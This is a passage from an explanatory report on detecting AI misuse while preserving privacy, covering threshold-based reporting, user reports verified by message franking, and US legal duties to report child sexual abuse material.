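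Finding the author is even harder. In FACTS, the tag stays with a message because everyone uses the same messaging app. A criminal who copies text from an AI system into an email removes any such tag. A developer that stores conversations could search them for the reported text, but it would have no conversations to search if the model ran on the criminal's own phone.

A fixed threshold also doesn't give differential privacy. If the threshold is 100 complaints, the hundredth changes the result from nothing to the complete message and its author's name. In principle, 100 people, or one person with 100 fake accounts, can expose any message they have received. This is more worrying when the message is an unpopular political opinion than when it is a scam.

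### Reporting one conversation

A user who receives a dangerous answer, or a person who receives an AI-written scam, can send the text to the developer. This reveals only that conversation, with the sender's consent, though it may also reveal information about people the text mentions. The developer gets details that a count lacks, such as how the scam works or what the model did wrong.

User reports of misuse work best when they come from a victim or witness, because people who misuse the system won't report themselves. These reports also can't replace a count of misuse, since users who report may differ greatly from those who don't.

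A false report could get an innocent person's account closed, so the developer needs to check that its model wrote the reported text. Messaging services check reports with a technique called message franking, which a hosted AI system could adapt. The server computes a short code from each conversation and a secret key, sends the code with the answer and stores nothing. If the user later discloses the conversation, the developer computes the code again and compares the two. This would fit zero data retention well. The technique is weaker for a model on the user's phone, because the key would also have to be there, and the user might extract it.

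### Legal duties to report

US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. A count of the flags in a shuffled batch, some of which are false, can't fulfil this duty because it doesn't give the developer an image or an account to report.

OpenAI makes an exception to zero retention. It scans images and files when customers upload them and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it, even for customers with Private Safety Processing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new detection tool and guidance for other developers in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

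Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires a company to report child sexual abuse material that it knows about, but not to search for it. A developer whose model runs entirely on users' phones may never see the images and so may have nothing to report. A company that scans uploads to a hosted system could use shuffled counts to estimate how common the material is, but it would still have to keep the flagged image and identify the account that sent it.
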